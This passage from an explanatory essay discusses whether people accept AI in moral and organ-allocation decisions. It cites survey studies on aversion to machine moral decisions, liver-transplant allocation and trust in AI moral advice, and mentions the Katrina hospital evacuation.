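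Changing the rule in the middle of a disaster also leaves patients no time to object. After Hurricane Katrina cut off Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans in 2005, the staff improvised an order of evacuation, with patients who could walk first and the critically ill last. A hospital that plans such a switch could publish the threshold that would trigger it, so that frail patients, who would lose from the switch, could challenge the threshold before a disaster.

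### Would people accept a machine's choice?

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies covering medicine, law, driving and war. People preferred a human decision-maker even when the machine's decision turned out well, partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. They objected less to a machine that only advised a person, but the aversion was hard to remove.

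Later results depend a good deal on the question asked. In *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (2023), Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues reported that 69 per cent of 172 British adults found it acceptable to use AI in allocating livers. Respondents expected AI to be more consistent and less biased than people, but worried it would miss important details. They valued accuracy and impartiality in a decision-maker more than empathy. Organ allocation may be unusual in this respect, since patients on a waiting list never meet the people who rank them.

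Two papers from 2025 seem to disagree about moral advice. Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral and trustworthy than that of a New York Times ethics columnist (*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*). Myers and Everett found that people trusted an AI adviser less than a human one, and that even those who agreed with the AI's advice expected to disagree with it more in future (*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*). Both findings can be true, because people may admire a machine's answer to one dilemma without trusting it with the next.

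Myers and Everett also found that people had less trust in advisers, human or AI, who favoured the greatest total benefit. This is a problem for the many allocation programs that try to maximise lives or years of life. Some of the resistance may be to the rule itself, and a human committee that applied the same rule would meet it too. The survey by Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues suggested that people also care about how a machine reaches its choice.

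None of these studies tested whether people accept a program more readily when patients helped to write its rule and can challenge the result, though the kidney debate suggests this might matter most. Public opinion is especially important here because organs are donated. About 73 per cent of the British respondents said the use of AI would not make them less likely to donate. If even a few of the others refused to donate, the lost organs could cancel out the benefit of a better ranking.
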